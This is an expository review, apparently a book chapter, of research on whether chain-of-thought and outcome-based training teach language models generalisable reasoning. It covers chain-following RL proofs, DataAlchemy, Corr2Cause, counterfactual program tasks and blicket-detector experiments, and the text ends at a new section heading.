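The Atom-Task models learned from correct written steps. Reasoning models mostly learn from a reward for the right final answer, and it is less obvious why this would teach steps that also work on longer problems. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that such a reward can teach them if the training problems include enough easy ones.

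In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that end is correct. If a widely believed conjecture about the limits of simple circuits is true, no network with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately for chains of every length. A single-layer network can solve the task by writing out the points.

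At first, the model steps forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts next to the end, a single forward step earns the reward, and training makes forward steps more likely. If it starts far away, it will almost certainly jump between the chains before it reaches an end. It is then equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward has almost nothing to do with the quality of the individual steps.

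According to the two theorems, the model learns to step forward almost every time if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed number of links from the end. The training required grows with n², and the skill extends to starting points not seen in training. If every training problem starts farther from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain, the model remains practically unchanged even after an amount of training that grows exponentially with n.

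Training also favors the direct route, even though a model that moved back and forth along the right chain for a long time would eventually get the same reward.

The proofs concern a very simple network under idealized training, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, and rewarded it for the final answer in the required format. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty measures how much reasoning the answer takes.

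| Training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Difficulty 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Difficulty 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to difficulty 10 did far better than the one trained only on the kind of problem in the test. Easy problems still helped when the researchers held fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, so variety alone can't explain the whole effect. But very easy problems alone were not enough. The 52.9% result is also far from the complete failure in the theorem, perhaps because a pretrained model already solves some hard problems and can learn from those successes.

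When the variables formed a single chain of dependence, 98 of 100 sampled correct solutions followed the same procedure, in which the model traced the chain back from the variable in question and then calculated the values forward. Another language model classified the solutions, so this count depends partly on how accurately it did so. Still, the result suggests that rewarding correct answers can produce a reusable method without demonstrations.

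### New pairs of familiar operations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses DataAlchemy, a set of artificial tasks that apply operations to short strings of letters. Researchers can train models from scratch on these tasks, so they know exactly what the models have seen. The two main operations are F1, the thirteen-letter shift that turns AABD into NNOQ, and F2, which moves the first letter to the end. A training example applies two operations in a row and shows the intermediate string.

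The models wrote the whole solution correctly every time on pairs of operations from training. When the researchers trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, only 0.01% of the solutions were entirely correct. This fell to 0% when the test included an operation that never occurred in training.

The mistakes followed a pattern. The researchers asked a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. The model correctly wrote UHFC as the intermediate string, but then wrote that F2 came next and answered HFCU. Models trained on three pairs failed in the same way. They got the intermediate string right in every case and the final answer right in 0.01%.

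Models also reached correct answers through wrong steps. When a model trained on F1 followed by F2 was tested on F2 followed by F1, every answer was correct but every intermediate string was wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the final result, so the model could apply them in the order it had learned and still get the right string. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, the steps and the answers were wrong every time.

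These failures were similar in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were right on 8.5% and 0.01% of the new pairs after further training on the same tasks. But the models quickly learned to handle the missing operations when about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training showed them. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, who ran these experiments, conclude that the reasoning of such models is "a brittle mirage" and regard the additional training as a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen.

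### What the theorem and the experiments establish

The paper supports this conclusion with a theorem as well as experiments. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no problems in common.

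The theorem gives an upper bound on the test loss, so a large bound doesn't imply that the model will do badly. Once Δ reaches one half, the term 2BΔ is at least B, which no loss can exceed, so the theorem no longer limits the test loss. A new pair of operations shares no cases with the training data, so Δ is 1. Δ would also be 1 for a test with familiar operations and entirely new strings, even if a model could pass that test perfectly. The theorem doesn't depend on written steps and would also hold for a model that answered directly.

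According to another theorem in the paper, the success rate falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel. But its proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a number below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning fails on novel tasks therefore comes from the experiments.

Some of the experiments were impossible to pass. If F2 never occurs in training, a model trained from scratch cannot learn what the symbol means, and a person with the same examples would fail too. The 0% score on new operations is therefore not evidence about reasoning. Another test had the same problem. The model was trained only on the letters A to M as input and then had to transform N to Z, but its training examples didn't show what came after Z.

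The 0.01% on the missing pair is more informative because both operations were familiar, but the training data were again ambiguous. If the three training pairs are F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, then F2 always follows when F1 comes first. The rule "after F1, apply F2" therefore fits the data as well as "apply whatever the instruction lists next". The models evidently learned the first rule, just as the agents trained on ambiguous odd-one-out games mostly settled on color. Written steps did not lead the models to the more general rule, which is an important limitation, but they may have been able to learn it from better data.

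The quick repair fits this interpretation. There are 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so if those were the pool of data, 0.015% would be about 70 examples. That is very few for learning an operation from scratch, but if a model has already learned the operation, it could easily be enough to show it that F1 sometimes follows F1.

### How both sets of results can hold

The DataAlchemy results do not contradict the theorem about combining familiar steps, because the theorem's main condition fails at the first step. In the test with HUSP, that step begins from the instruction to apply F1 twice, which the model had never seen. The model had to transform the string and copy out the remaining instruction. It transformed the string correctly but got the remaining instruction wrong. Everything after that followed correctly from the instruction it had written.

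Strictly, the condition also fails in Atom-Task, since models trained on three operations never saw a list of nine. They succeeded anyway, so the theorem can't fully explain why. Something about their training must have led them to treat longer lists like the shorter ones they had seen.

Varied training data is the most likely reason. The Atom-Task models saw five operations in many orders, so a rule such as "after reversing, always rotate" would soon have failed. The equation-solving models also needed training problems of varying difficulty, and Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable learner did poorly when its training covered too few causal graphs. There is a hint of the same effect in DataAlchemy, where models trained only on four-letter strings failed completely on strings of three or five letters, but did better when the researchers varied the effective length of the training text.

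Keeping track of the state matters too, but it is not enough. DataAlchemy's traces also include the remaining operation, and the models wrote the wrong one. A record of the state can prevent a model from losing its place in a long chain, but only if the model has learned to copy the record from the problem rather than repeat a pattern from training.

The evidence on scale is harder to interpret. Size made no difference to the models trained from scratch on DataAlchemy. Pretraining might help, because a pretrained model has seen many lists of instructions and learned that they can be put in any order. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were pretrained and still failed, but the researchers had first trained them on roughly three million examples from the same narrow set. This shows that intensive narrow training can make even a capable model rigid, but leaves open how such a model would do if the prompt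 explained F1 and F2.

A fairer test of the mirage claim would use more operations. Ten operations give 100 ordered pairs, so researchers could leave out five pairs and still include every operation in both positions with many different partners. The training data would then give strong evidence for following the instruction as written. If models still failed on the missing pairs, the cause would be how they learn rather than the training data. If they passed, they might still be using a more flexible form of pattern matching, but that is a separate dispute.

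## Written reasoning on causal questions posed in text

In DataAlchemy's puzzles, the model only has to carry out operations named in the prompt. Causal questions rarely come with such instructions. The model has to decide what the evidence implies, and sometimes whether it is enough to answer the question. Researchers have tested this with questions that supply all the evidence in the text, so the model doesn't need to run experiments and only its reasoning can vary.

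### From correlations to a causal graph

Correlations alone can sometimes show which variable causes which. The standard way to work this out is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Let A be a flat battery, B an empty fuel tank and C a car that won't start. Records of many cars show that A and B each correlate with C, but that A and B are independent of each other. The algorithm has four steps:

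1. *Connect everything.* Draw a line between each pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. *Erase lines.* Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, or become independent when you hold some other variables fixed. A and B are independent, so A–B goes.
3. *Find common effects.* Take any two variables that each have a line to a third but none to each other. If you did not have to hold the third one fixed in step 2, draw both arrows toward it. Here that gives A → C ← B.
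4. *Fill in the rest.* Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a loop or a common effect that step 3 has ruled out.

Step 3 works because A and B would correlate if C caused both or lay between them in a chain. They are independent only if C is their common effect, also called a collider.

In the barometer example, by contrast, the needle and the storm become independent only when the pressure is held fixed, so step 3 draws no arrows. The algorithm ends with two undirected lines, which represent the three graphs that fit the logbook.

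The algorithm assumes that the true graph has no loops and that no hidden variable affects two of the listed ones. It also assumes that once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. Finally, it assumes that no two variables are independent by coincidence, as they would be if one affected the other by two routes that cancelled exactly. Statisticians call this last assumption faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a reasoning trace.

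*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test based on this algorithm. A program generated the distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and put into words the correlations and independences that follow from each one. Each question lists these statements, using variable names such as A and B, and then gives a claim, for instance that A directly causes C. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the statements. A model can't recall facts about variables called A and B, so the test avoids the main difficulty with causal questions about smoking or chocolate.

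About 85% of the test claims are invalid, so a model that always answers no is right about 85% of the time. The usual measure is therefore the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct and R is the share of valid claims it answers yes to. On a scale of 0 to 100, always answering no scores 0, while random guessing scored 20.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1.

After training on the test's own kind of question, the best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet. The PC algorithm doesn't depend on variable names, so the models must have learned something narrower.

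### Supplying the algorithm and writing down the graph

The next studies put the PC algorithm in the prompt. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split it into eight fixed questions, gave worked examples for each, and passed only the answers from one question to the next. PaLM 2's score rose from 30, with ordinary worked examples, to 64. All five models did better this way than with any other prompt tested, including one that told them to use the algorithm but didn't lead them through it. Renaming the variables in the worked examples did not lower PaLM 2's score. The model was almost always right with up to four variables but did worse with five or six.

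In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tried something similar with reasoning models. Their pipeline uses separate prompts for the lines, the common effects, the remaining directions and the claim. Small programs turn each reply into a clean list for the next prompt. The paper reports a nearly threefold improvement, but that compares OpenAI's o3-mini, at 83.8, with older models such as GPT-4. o3-mini scored 66.3 with the whole algorithm in a single prompt, so splitting the task added 17.5 points. It also raised the number of tokens per question from about 4,000 to 11,000. The benefit could come from this extra computation, since there was no control that used as many tokens in another way.

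The pipeline shows where the errors arise. On a scale of 0 to 1, o3-mini scored 1.00 for the lines, 0.99 for the common effects, 0.95 for the remaining directions and 0.84 for the final claim. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model, made errors much earlier. A single statement of independence is enough to erase a line, but Llama 3.3 seems to have weighed the statements as evidence, since the lines it got wrong had fewer of them on average than the lines it got right (2.86 against 4.13).

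*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the algorithm from the written graph. A CPDAG, the graph that the PC algorithm produces, has an arrow where all the graphs that fit agree on a direction and a plain line where they don't. In the first turn, the model reasons and then enters this graph in a form with fixed fields. In the second turn, it gets the form back and judges the claim. No outside program solves any part of the problem.

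One test question is whether A and C, two of five variables, have a common effect. Steps 1 to 3 of the algorithm show that A and B both cause C and E, but leave the lines C–D and A–D without a direction. C must cause D, because an arrow from D to C would make C a common effect of B and D, which step 3 has ruled out. A must also cause D, because an arrow from D to A would complete a loop. D is therefore a common effect of A and C, and the answer is yes. With the algorithm in its prompt, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly erased the line between A and D, and answered no. When it had to enter the graph in the form before answering, it got every arrow right and answered yes.

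The form raised this model's average score over three runs from 77.5 to 86.5, though the gain varied from 4.0 to 12.8 points. The table shows the results of single runs in which Sun and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

| Qwen3.5-27B on Corr2Cause | F1 |
|---|---|
| Algorithm in the prompt, answer in one turn | 73.0 |
| Algorithm, analysis in prose, answer in a second turn | 67.6 |
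| Algorithm, graph in a form, answer in a second turn | 86.4 |
| The same without a reasoning trace before the form | 72.0 |
| The same without software that enforces the form | 76.9 |
| Graph in a form, without the algorithm | 36.2 |

The gain depends on both the algorithm and the written graph. A model that had to write a graph without instructions for deriving it did far worse than one that had the algorithm and wrote only prose. Once the model had the algorithm, writing the graph added more than ten points in these runs, while an extra turn of prose lowered the score, mostly because the model gave more false yes answers. The reasoning trace also contributed, presumably because the model worked out the graph there before entering it in the form. Sun and colleagues report no run that omitted both the algorithm and the form, so the effect of a graph on a model that has to find its own method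 is unknown.

In their comparison, the instructions for the one-turn baseline left out step 3's condition about what had to be held fixed, which distinguishes the barometer from the car. This omission may have caused some of the baseline's errors. However, a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 75.9 on its baseline, 74.5 when it received the form's instructions but answered directly, and 85.7 when it filled in the form. Better instructions therefore don't seem to explain the gain.

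The model also used the content of the graph. Sun and colleagues hid the original statements and replaced the correct graph with another valid one that made the opposite answer true. The model switched to that answer in 90% of cases, whereas reordering the graph's entries changed 1% of answers. When the original statements were visible and contradicted the new graph, the model switched in only 28% of cases. The model can therefore reason from the graph, but it doesn't rely on it alone.

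On seven-variable problems with random graphs, the form raised the score from 28.4 to 91.9 in a single run. Long prose has no fixed place for a fact such as "A and D are connected", and the number of such facts grows quickly with the number of variables. The benefit was much smaller for models that already did well, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which rose from 85.4 to 88.6. On a test about family relationships, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse with a graph, getting 18% and 22% of answers right, compared with 71% and 55% with prose notes. Finding a great-aunt means combining several relationships, and the model still has to do this when the relationships are in a graph.

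### Judging two causes of one effect

Every claim in Corr2Cause has a right answer, but everyday causal judgments are often less definite, because nobody has specified how common or how strong the causes are. Suppose a car won't start and you suspect a flat battery. If you then learn that the tank is empty, a flat battery becomes less likely, because the empty tank is enough to explain the failure. This drop in probability is called explaining away.

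In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 such tasks, which 48 students had done in an earlier study. Each task describes two independent causes of one effect in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The model has to estimate how likely one of these three variables is, given what is known about the others. The researchers created eight conditions by varying three things. The variables had meaningful names or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", the prompt did or didn't contain irrelevant sentences, and the model answered directly or after a chain of thought.

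To see whether a model's 11 answers belonged together, they fitted a causal model to them. It uses the noisy-OR formula:

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, if present, produces the effect, and b is the chance that something else does. The effect does not occur only if everything that could produce it fails to. With b = 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, the effect has a probability of 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and 96.4% with both.

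Dettki and colleagues measured explaining away as

P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 0) − P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 1)

If each cause is present half the time, the probability of one cause given the effect is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89, when the other cause is absent, and 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54, when it is present. The difference is 0.35, but in people's answers it was only about 0.1. Most models explained away much more strongly than people did. People also let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, although the story said that the causes were independent. Most models did not make this mistake.

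Chain-of-thought prompting made many models more consistent. The researchers fitted the formula to ten of a model's answers and used it to predict the eleventh. The predictions were generally more accurate when the model had reasoned first, and the improvement was greatest when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences. Those sentences also weakened explaining away in many models, and reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much steadier across the eight conditions with reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was already steady without it.

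These tasks have no correct answers to compare with, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct ones. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to anything else, while people allowed for causes that the story didn't mention. Allowing for such causes can make weak explaining away reasonable. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example above reduces explaining away from 0.35 to 0.12, close to the human figure. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider other causes, so the models may have read them more literally than people did. Reasoning seems to have improved the models' ability to apply one interpretation throughout and ignore distractions.

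### Questions that look alike but have opposite answers

Random names prevent a model from relying on what it knows about the variables, but it can still answer from the wording of a question. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tried to make that strategy fail by writing pairs of similar questions about the same events. One asks whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). One question of each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that gives the answer it learned for the most similar question will be wrong. Other pairs reverse the causal relationships, so the form of the question doesn't reveal the answer either.

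The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B in three ways. The first used only questions and answers, and the second put causal reasoning steps before each answer. The third also included the steps, but as training went on, the model no longer had to predict the earliest ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
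| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| All steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Steps gradually hidden | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Wang, Zhu and Li conclude that success requires reasoning from the causal structure, but the steps also supplied facts. For the umbrella pair, the training text would include the facts that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that adjusting for the monsoon closes the "backdoor" between them, which means the monsoon is their common cause. These facts also answer the twin question, and the model trained on answers alone never received them. As with the odd-one-out agents, the explanations may have helped by adding information, so the large gain is not clear evidence of better inference.

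The last two rows offer a fairer comparison because both models had the same steps. Hiding the steps helped on chains and made little difference elsewhere. It helped more when the researchers put a fixed passage of irrelevant text before the steps in training. Average accuracy then fell by 16.1 points for the model that learned to write every step and by 9.2 points for the model with hidden steps. Wang, Zhu and Li take this as a sign that the second model had moved the reasoning into its parameters, but their training formula supports a more modest reading. Although the hidden steps no longer counted toward the loss, the model still read them before predicting the answer. The irrelevant passage came first, so it was also the first thing the model no longer had to learn to reproduce, which alone could have made it less harmful.

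### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual question usually asks about a case with features that nobody recorded. Pearl's method for answering it has three steps: inferring those features from what happened (abduction), changing the one thing the question supposes was different (intervention), and working out the result (prediction).

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) turned this into questions about short computer programs. One program draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, the output is x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, the output is r − x. The question is what an input of 10 would have produced in the same run, given that an input of 20 produced 23.

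- *Abduction.* 20 + r = 23 gives r = 3. The other rule is impossible, because r × 20 would be at least 100.
- *Intervention.* Set x to 10 and keep r at 3.
- *Prediction.* The output would have been 3 − 10 = −7.

If the question reveals that r is 3, the model has nothing left to infer, and the question becomes one about an intervention. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier counterfactual tests were of this easier kind and so made models look better than they were. In their own tests, strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 25–40% in accuracy when they had to infer the hidden number.

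Reasoning models did better on most of these programs. Several hidden numbers can fit the same output, so the table gives the percentage of questions on which a model found all the correct numbers and no others.

| Model | Simple branches | Nested branches | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.2 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
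| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

The first two models are fairly closely matched, since both are Qwen models of the same size, but the second learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The second model did far better on loops but only modestly better when three numbers were hidden, and on that task o4-mini was hardly better than GPT-4o. Long reasoning may help most when a model has to follow many steps in order. With three unknowns, it also has to keep track of many possible combinations.

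In the failed traces, some models tried every possible hidden value, some assumed a convenient one such as r = 3, and others kept splitting the problem into more cases. Assuming a value is wrong, but trying every value is a valid method of abduction when there are only seven, and it fails only if the model skips values or stops early. According to o4-mini's grading of the traces, larger Qwen models made fewer calculation errors but didn't follow the three steps more faithfully.

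In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. For example, 12 apples at $2 each cost $24. At $3 each they would cost $36, and with the price back at $2 they cost $24 again.

Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models, using standard sets of math and programming questions. On school math, most models were right more often than they were consistent, while on programming questions the reverse was generally true. In the traces the researchers examined, inconsistency typically came from undoing the change incorrectly. They also used the test as a filter, sampling new attempts until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on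 school math problems with an added condition, gave mixed results on altered programming questions and barely helped on the original math problems.

Worked examples of the three-part format made some Qwen models worse. In one case, a Qwen model following the examples undid its change incorrectly. When given only instructions, it checked its work as it usually does and corrected a similar error. Examples of one way of reasoning can evidently displace a better one that the model already has.

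The test is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than its name, double counterfactual consistency, suggests. A model that calculates $35 for the apples at $3 can still pass by answering $24 to the first and third questions, because the third repeats the first. The model also writes all three answers in a single trace, so it can copy the first answer. The problem contains no hidden information, so by Vashishtha and colleagues' standard these questions are about interventions, not counterfactuals. The method mainly checks whether a model can make a change and undo it without losing track.

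Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 open questions about real-world counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers judged the explanations. GPT-5.4 turned each response into a graph of causal claims and checked whether the text supported each link. It also graded each response on points specific to the question, such as sticking to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

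The final score is the average of the two grades. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last of six with 52.0. All the models' links were sounder on questions about science and technology than on questions about history and society. Wang, Du and colleagues describe three recurring faults that can occur even in a fluent and plausible essay: missing steps between cause and effect, a gradual return to real-world facts, and chains of events that don't connect.

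The first grade measures whether a response states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true, and a terse response could lose points for leaving out the obvious. The judge came from the same developer as the winning model and may have favored its style. Every model answered from the same template, so the ranking doesn't show what a reasoning trace contributed. Across the three studies, written reasoning helped most clearly with the programs, where the task is exact and the steps are known in advance.

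### Training on causal problems

Vashishtha and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on counterfactual questions about programs with simple branches. They trained one group to imitate the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right set of answers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, again as the percentage of exactly correct answers.

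| Training | Simple branches | Nested branches | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitating traces | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reward for answers | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Programs with three hidden numbers have a different causal graph from the training programs, because more unknown causes feed into the output. Reinforcement learning doubled accuracy on them, while imitation added about five points. On word problems with a hidden cost or quantity, reinforcement learning again helped models of all three sizes tested, and imitation did not. Absolute scores are still low, especially on programs with loops, where the models trained with reinforcement learning often chose the right strategy but then miscalculated.

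A later study got better results from imitation-style training by using far more varied problems. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes UniCo, a program that generates causal problems of 18 types across all three of Pearl's levels and expresses them as formulas, computer code or stories. Its method for generating graphs builds on the one used in Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable experiment, and it rejects any graph with the same structure as an earlier one. The training problems use 4,238 different graphs with three to ten variables, and the test problems use 372.

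In the barometer example, P(storm | do(pressure low)) equals P(storm | pressure low) because nothing in the graph affects both the pressure and the storm. A model can therefore answer correctly while ignoring the difference between observing low pressure and causing it. Before filtering, 57.9% of UniCo's questions about interventions and counterfactuals had a similar shortcut. Dai and colleagues removed enough of these questions to keep a model from learning to ignore the distinction.

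Training on about 66,600 problems raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the test from 24.2% to 51.2%, above the 34.9% of the untrained Qwen3-32B. Olmo-3-7B gained less, rising from 24.4% to 38.2%. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 83.7% on judging whether the available data could settle a question about an intervention, but only 33.4% on finding the probability of a counterfactual outcome. On seven outside tests, including Corr2Cause, models trained on UniCo did 8.1% better on average than models trained on earlier collections of causal problems. Their reasoning on medical, legal and tabular questions also scored 20.2% higher on measures of faithfulness than that of the untrained models.

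The two studies seem to disagree about whether supervised training transfers. A likely reason is the variety of the training data. Vashishtha and colleagues generated their training programs from eight templates, all with the same kind of branching, and Dai and colleagues found that the range of both question types and formats mattered. But the studies also used different base models and tests of transfer. Training one model on both collections, by imitation and by reinforcement, would show how much each factor matters.

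## Models that choose their own experiments

The problems in UniCo give a model all the evidence it will get. But an investigator has to collect evidence by choosing a test, reading the result and deciding what to test next, often without a fixed list of experiments like the one Lampinen and colleagues' small agents could copy.

### Any of these objects, or all of them

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Developmental psychologists introduced it in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. Blickets look no different from the other objects, so the player has to find them by trying combinations. The player also has to work out which rule the machine follows. One blicket is enough to light it under the "any" (disjunctive) rule, while the "all" (conjunctive) rule requires every blicket to be on it.

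A full hypothesis names a set of blickets and a rule. Four objects form 16 possible sets, so with two rules there are 32 hypotheses, and N objects give 2^(N+1). Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measured what a player learns from a test by how many hypotheses it eliminates:

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

Information is measured in bits, and a test that halves the number of hypotheses gains one bit. In two of the 32 hypotheses, one for each rule, no object is a blicket. Assume the machine never lights up in either case, and suppose the player starts by testing object 1 alone.

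- *The machine lights.* Under the "any" rule, object 1 is a blicket and each of the other three may or may not be, which makes eight hypotheses. Under the "all" rule, object 1 must be the only blicket. Nine hypotheses remain, and the gain is log₂(32/9), or 1.83 bits.
- *The machine stays dark.* The other 23 hypotheses remain, and the gain is log₂(32/23), or 0.48 bits.

One could instead argue that a machine with no blickets is always on under the "all" rule, since none of its blickets is missing. The numbers would then be 10 and 22. Under the first assumption, with all 32 hypotheses equally likely, the test yields 0.86 bits on average. Testing two objects together is better, because it leaves 15 hypotheses if the machine lights and 17 if it doesn't. This yields almost exactly one bit on average, the most a test with two outcomes can yield.

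The "all" rule is harder to discover. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the blickets and the player tests each of the four objects alone. Under the "any" rule, the machine lights only for objects 1 and 2, which leaves only the correct hypothesis. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays dark all four times, which leaves 13 hypotheses: the eleven sets of two or more objects under the "all" rule, and the two hypotheses with no blickets. The same four tests provide five bits of information under the "any" rule but only 1.3 under the "all" rule.

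### Adults and models at the same machine

Samiei and colleagues renamed the objects "nexioms", because adults and language models may have read about blickets. They recruited 306 adults and let a third of them explore a machine with four objects, two of which were nexioms. Half of this group had an "any" machine and half an "all" machine. Six language models played the same game 24 times with each rule. The table shows the number of games in which a player identified both the right objects and the right rule.

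| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Humans and models all did worse with the "all" rule, but GPT-5 still succeeded more often than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues report that models generally remained below the "top" humans, but they selected those people for getting every answer right, so no model could have beaten them. The counts for models are also less reliable than they look, because four objects have only six possible pairs, so each model was tested on the same six machines four times, with the randomness in its choice of words turned off.

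In successful games with the "all" rule, adults used 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 used 10.4. There are only 15 combinations to try, so neither was very efficient.

DeepSeek's reasoning model did much better than its chat model, but this doesn't establish that writing a trace helps, because the models may also differ in their training. Each model also chose its own tests, so the reasoning model may have had better evidence rather than drawn better conclusions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model both write traces, yet the gap between them on the "all" rule (22 against 8) is twice the gap between the two DeepSeek models.

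Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is more informative. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models on a harder blicket game, which had up to eight objects and sometimes followed an exclusive-or rule. Reasoning raised the success rate from 11% to 32% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25% to 50% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 64% to 57% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning can therefore help a good deal with this kind of task, though not in every model.

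Of the other two thirds of the adults, some watched an explorer's tests and outcomes, while others proposed tests but saw the outcomes of an explorer's tests instead. Seeing the results of one's own tests made a large difference. With the "all" rule, 69% of explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing their results.

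### A leaning toward "any"

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found the same weakness in earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models reliably inferred "any" rules but struggled with "all" rules that the evidence supported equally well or better. Larger models and chain-of-thought prompts did not remove the bias.

One of their tests fixed the experiments in advance, so the models only had to draw the inference. Object A fails to light the machine three times, and object B fails once. Then A and C together light it. Nobody tests C alone, so either C is the only blicket and the rule is "any", or A and C are both blickets and the rule is "all". Whether a model calls A a blicket shows which rule it is using. The models' answers resembled those of adults, who tend to assume "any", more than those of young children, who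 are more willing to accept "all".

The bias also affected how the models explored. They tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner when the machine followed the "any" rule. By contrast, four-year-olds performed about 12.4 actions with either rule, as Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*.

GX-Chen and colleagues reasoned that the models knew about "all" rules but gave them too little weight from the start. Their remedy has three steps:

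1. The model proposes many hypotheses, and a program discards duplicates. Every remaining hypothesis counts as equally likely, however readily the model came up with it.
2. The model chooses actions that should eliminate as many of these hypotheses as possible.
3. It drops the hypotheses that the results contradict, and returns to step 2.

When it started with enough hypotheses, GPT-4o did as well on "all" machines as on "any" machines, even with eight objects and 512 possibilities. The written list kept unlikely hypotheses under consideration until the evidence could support them, though it gave the model no new facts about the machine.

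### Tests that can only agree

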